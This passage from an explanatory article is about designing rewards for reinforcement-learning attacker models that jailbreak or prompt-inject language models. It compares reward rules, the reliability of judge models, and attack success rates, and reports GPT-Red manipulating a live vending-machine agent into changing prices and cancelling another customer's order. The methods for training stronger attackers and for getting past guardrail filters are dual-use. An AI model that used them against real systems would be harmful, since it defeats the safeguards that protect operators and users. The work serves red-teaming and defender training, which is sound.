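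Sparse rewards are a bigger problem. Suppose each new attack on a hard target works 1% of the time, and an attack that has worked once works again 30% of the time. If the attacker submits an attack that worked in practice whenever it has one, and a new attack otherwise, all 32 submitted attacks fail in about 46% of groups, while all 160 practice runs fail in only 20%. So more than twice as many groups give the attacker nothing to learn from when a pass-or-fail reward depends on the submitted attack instead of the best practice run.

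Graded scores reduce this problem, as they do for other rewards. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a small test on Qwen3-8B in which an attacker trained with a judge's graded score succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 82% for one trained with a pass-or-fail reward.

Another option is to reward some of the steps before success. GPT-Red gets zero reward for any failed attack, whether it is invalid or a valid injection. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) instead gives a low reward for output that contains no readable attack, a slightly higher one for a well-formed attack that fails, and a high one for an attack that succeeds. This gives a weak attacker something to learn from, but only until it has mastered the format. One reason to keep the extra reward for correct format small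 is that a formatting bonus distracted the attacker from attacking in the experiments of Wen and colleagues.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, by researchers at a bank, rewards a step closer to the real goal. When a filter screens messages before they reach the target, an attack that gets past the filter can earn partial reward even if the target then refuses.

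They also remove a session from the update if the target returns nothing or the program can't read the judge's verdict. This matters more under a submitted-attack reward, because the score depends on one run. If a server fails during that run, a reward of zero would teach the attacker to avoid an attack that may have been excellent. An invalid attack should still get zero.

The attacker can also find a good attack and submit a worse one. Its whole session then earns a low reward, and the update may make the good attack less likely.

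The closest measurement of this loss comes from conversations, where the response an attacker stops on is in effect its submission. Feng and colleagues counted how many of the conversations that contained a success ended on a failure. They describe these losses as successes that the attacker "did not know it had". Depending on the goals and the judge, the share was 3.7% to 13.4% for SEMA-Auto and 10.9% to 30.8% for SEMA, which can't react to the target's responses.

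An attacker with refinement rounds could do better, since it can go back to an earlier attack, while an attacker in a conversation can't return to an earlier turn. But it also has to judge whether an attack that worked once will work again, which these figures don't measure.

### Letting a program choose

As a compromise, a program outside the attacker can pick the attack with the highest score in the session, run it again several times on fresh targets and use the average score as the reward. The attacker no longer loses reward by choosing badly, and reliability is still rewarded. With five fresh runs, the average advantage of Y over the group rises to 0.83, as in the table above.

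Running each session's submitted attack five more times would double the target runs in a group of 32 sessions, from 160 to 320. On a hard target, the developer can avoid most of these extra runs by rerunning only attacks that succeeded during practice and giving the other sessions zero. If each try succeeds 1% of the time, only one or two of the 32 sessions need reruns, which adds about eight target runs. The number of reruns grows as the attacker improves.

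The program can still pick the wrong attack. With a pass-or-fail scorer, several attacks in a session may tie at 1. The program should then pick the one that succeeded most often.

The reward also shouldn't depend on a single score from a judge model. Feng and colleagues took conversations that two other attackers had ended because a judge scored them as successes, and had each judge score the same responses again. One judge repeated its verdict in 82.8% of cases and the other in 92.0%. When the first judge's second score fell below the threshold for success, it was usually 0 out of 100, the lowest possible. Different judges agreed less often. A second judge counted as successes only 61.6% of the conversations that TRACE had ended because one classifier marked them as successful. This is another reason to score the reruns with a second judge.

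A drawback of rewarding the best round is that the attacker never has to choose which of its attacks to submit. That is fine if it will always work inside the developer's own pipeline, where a program can select the best attack, but less suitable if it must act alone against a live system.

### Choosing a rule by its use

No published experiment appears to compare a best-round reward with a submitted-attack reward while keeping everything else the same. The GPT-Red paper reports no run that rewarded the best practice attempt, and OpenAI doesn't explain why it rewards only the submitted attack. So developers have to choose based on what they want the attacker for.

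A best-round reward is best suited to searching for any weakness, especially against a strong target. The developer wants to know about X as well as Y, and an attacker that stops trying X after one success may miss a fault worth fixing. Applying max@k to whole sessions takes this approach further. A team that already has an attacker trained on submitted attacks can still use it for searching if the team saves the practice runs, since an attack that earned no reward may still have worked.

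A risk estimate should reflect the opportunities a real attacker would have, whatever reward the developer used in training. If an attacker can practise on a copy of the system but gets only one attempt at the real one, the right test is to choose one attack and run it again. OpenAI tried something like this with an agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a close simulation, then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included changing prices and cancelling another customer's order. However, this was only one machine, and the simulation was unusually good.

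To measure the risk from one attack, Feng and colleagues likewise score only the response an attacker stops on. They argue that an attacker credited for success at any of $N$ turns should be compared with a single-message attacker given $N$ attempts.

The success rate of a single attack understates the risk from a real attacker who can try again. A version of SEMA-Auto trained against GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 38.4% of HarmBench goals in one conversation and on 74.2% within ten.

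When attacks are used to train a defender, reliability is useful only up to a point. If the trainer runs the defender eight times on the same attack and compares the results, as GRPO does, and all eight runs end the same way, the defender learns nothing from them.

| How often the attack works | Groups of eight runs that all end the same way |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 25% (X) | 10% |
| 80% (Y) | 17% |
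| 100% | 100% |

X is slightly more useful than Y for this purpose, and an attack that never fails is useless until the defender starts to resist it. The defender needs attacks whose successes are real and neither very rare nor certain. A submitted-attack reward helps by discouraging flukes. The compromise with several reruns helps more, because it also lets the developer estimate each attack's success rate. The developer can then keep the attacks with middling success rates and measure them again as the defender improves.
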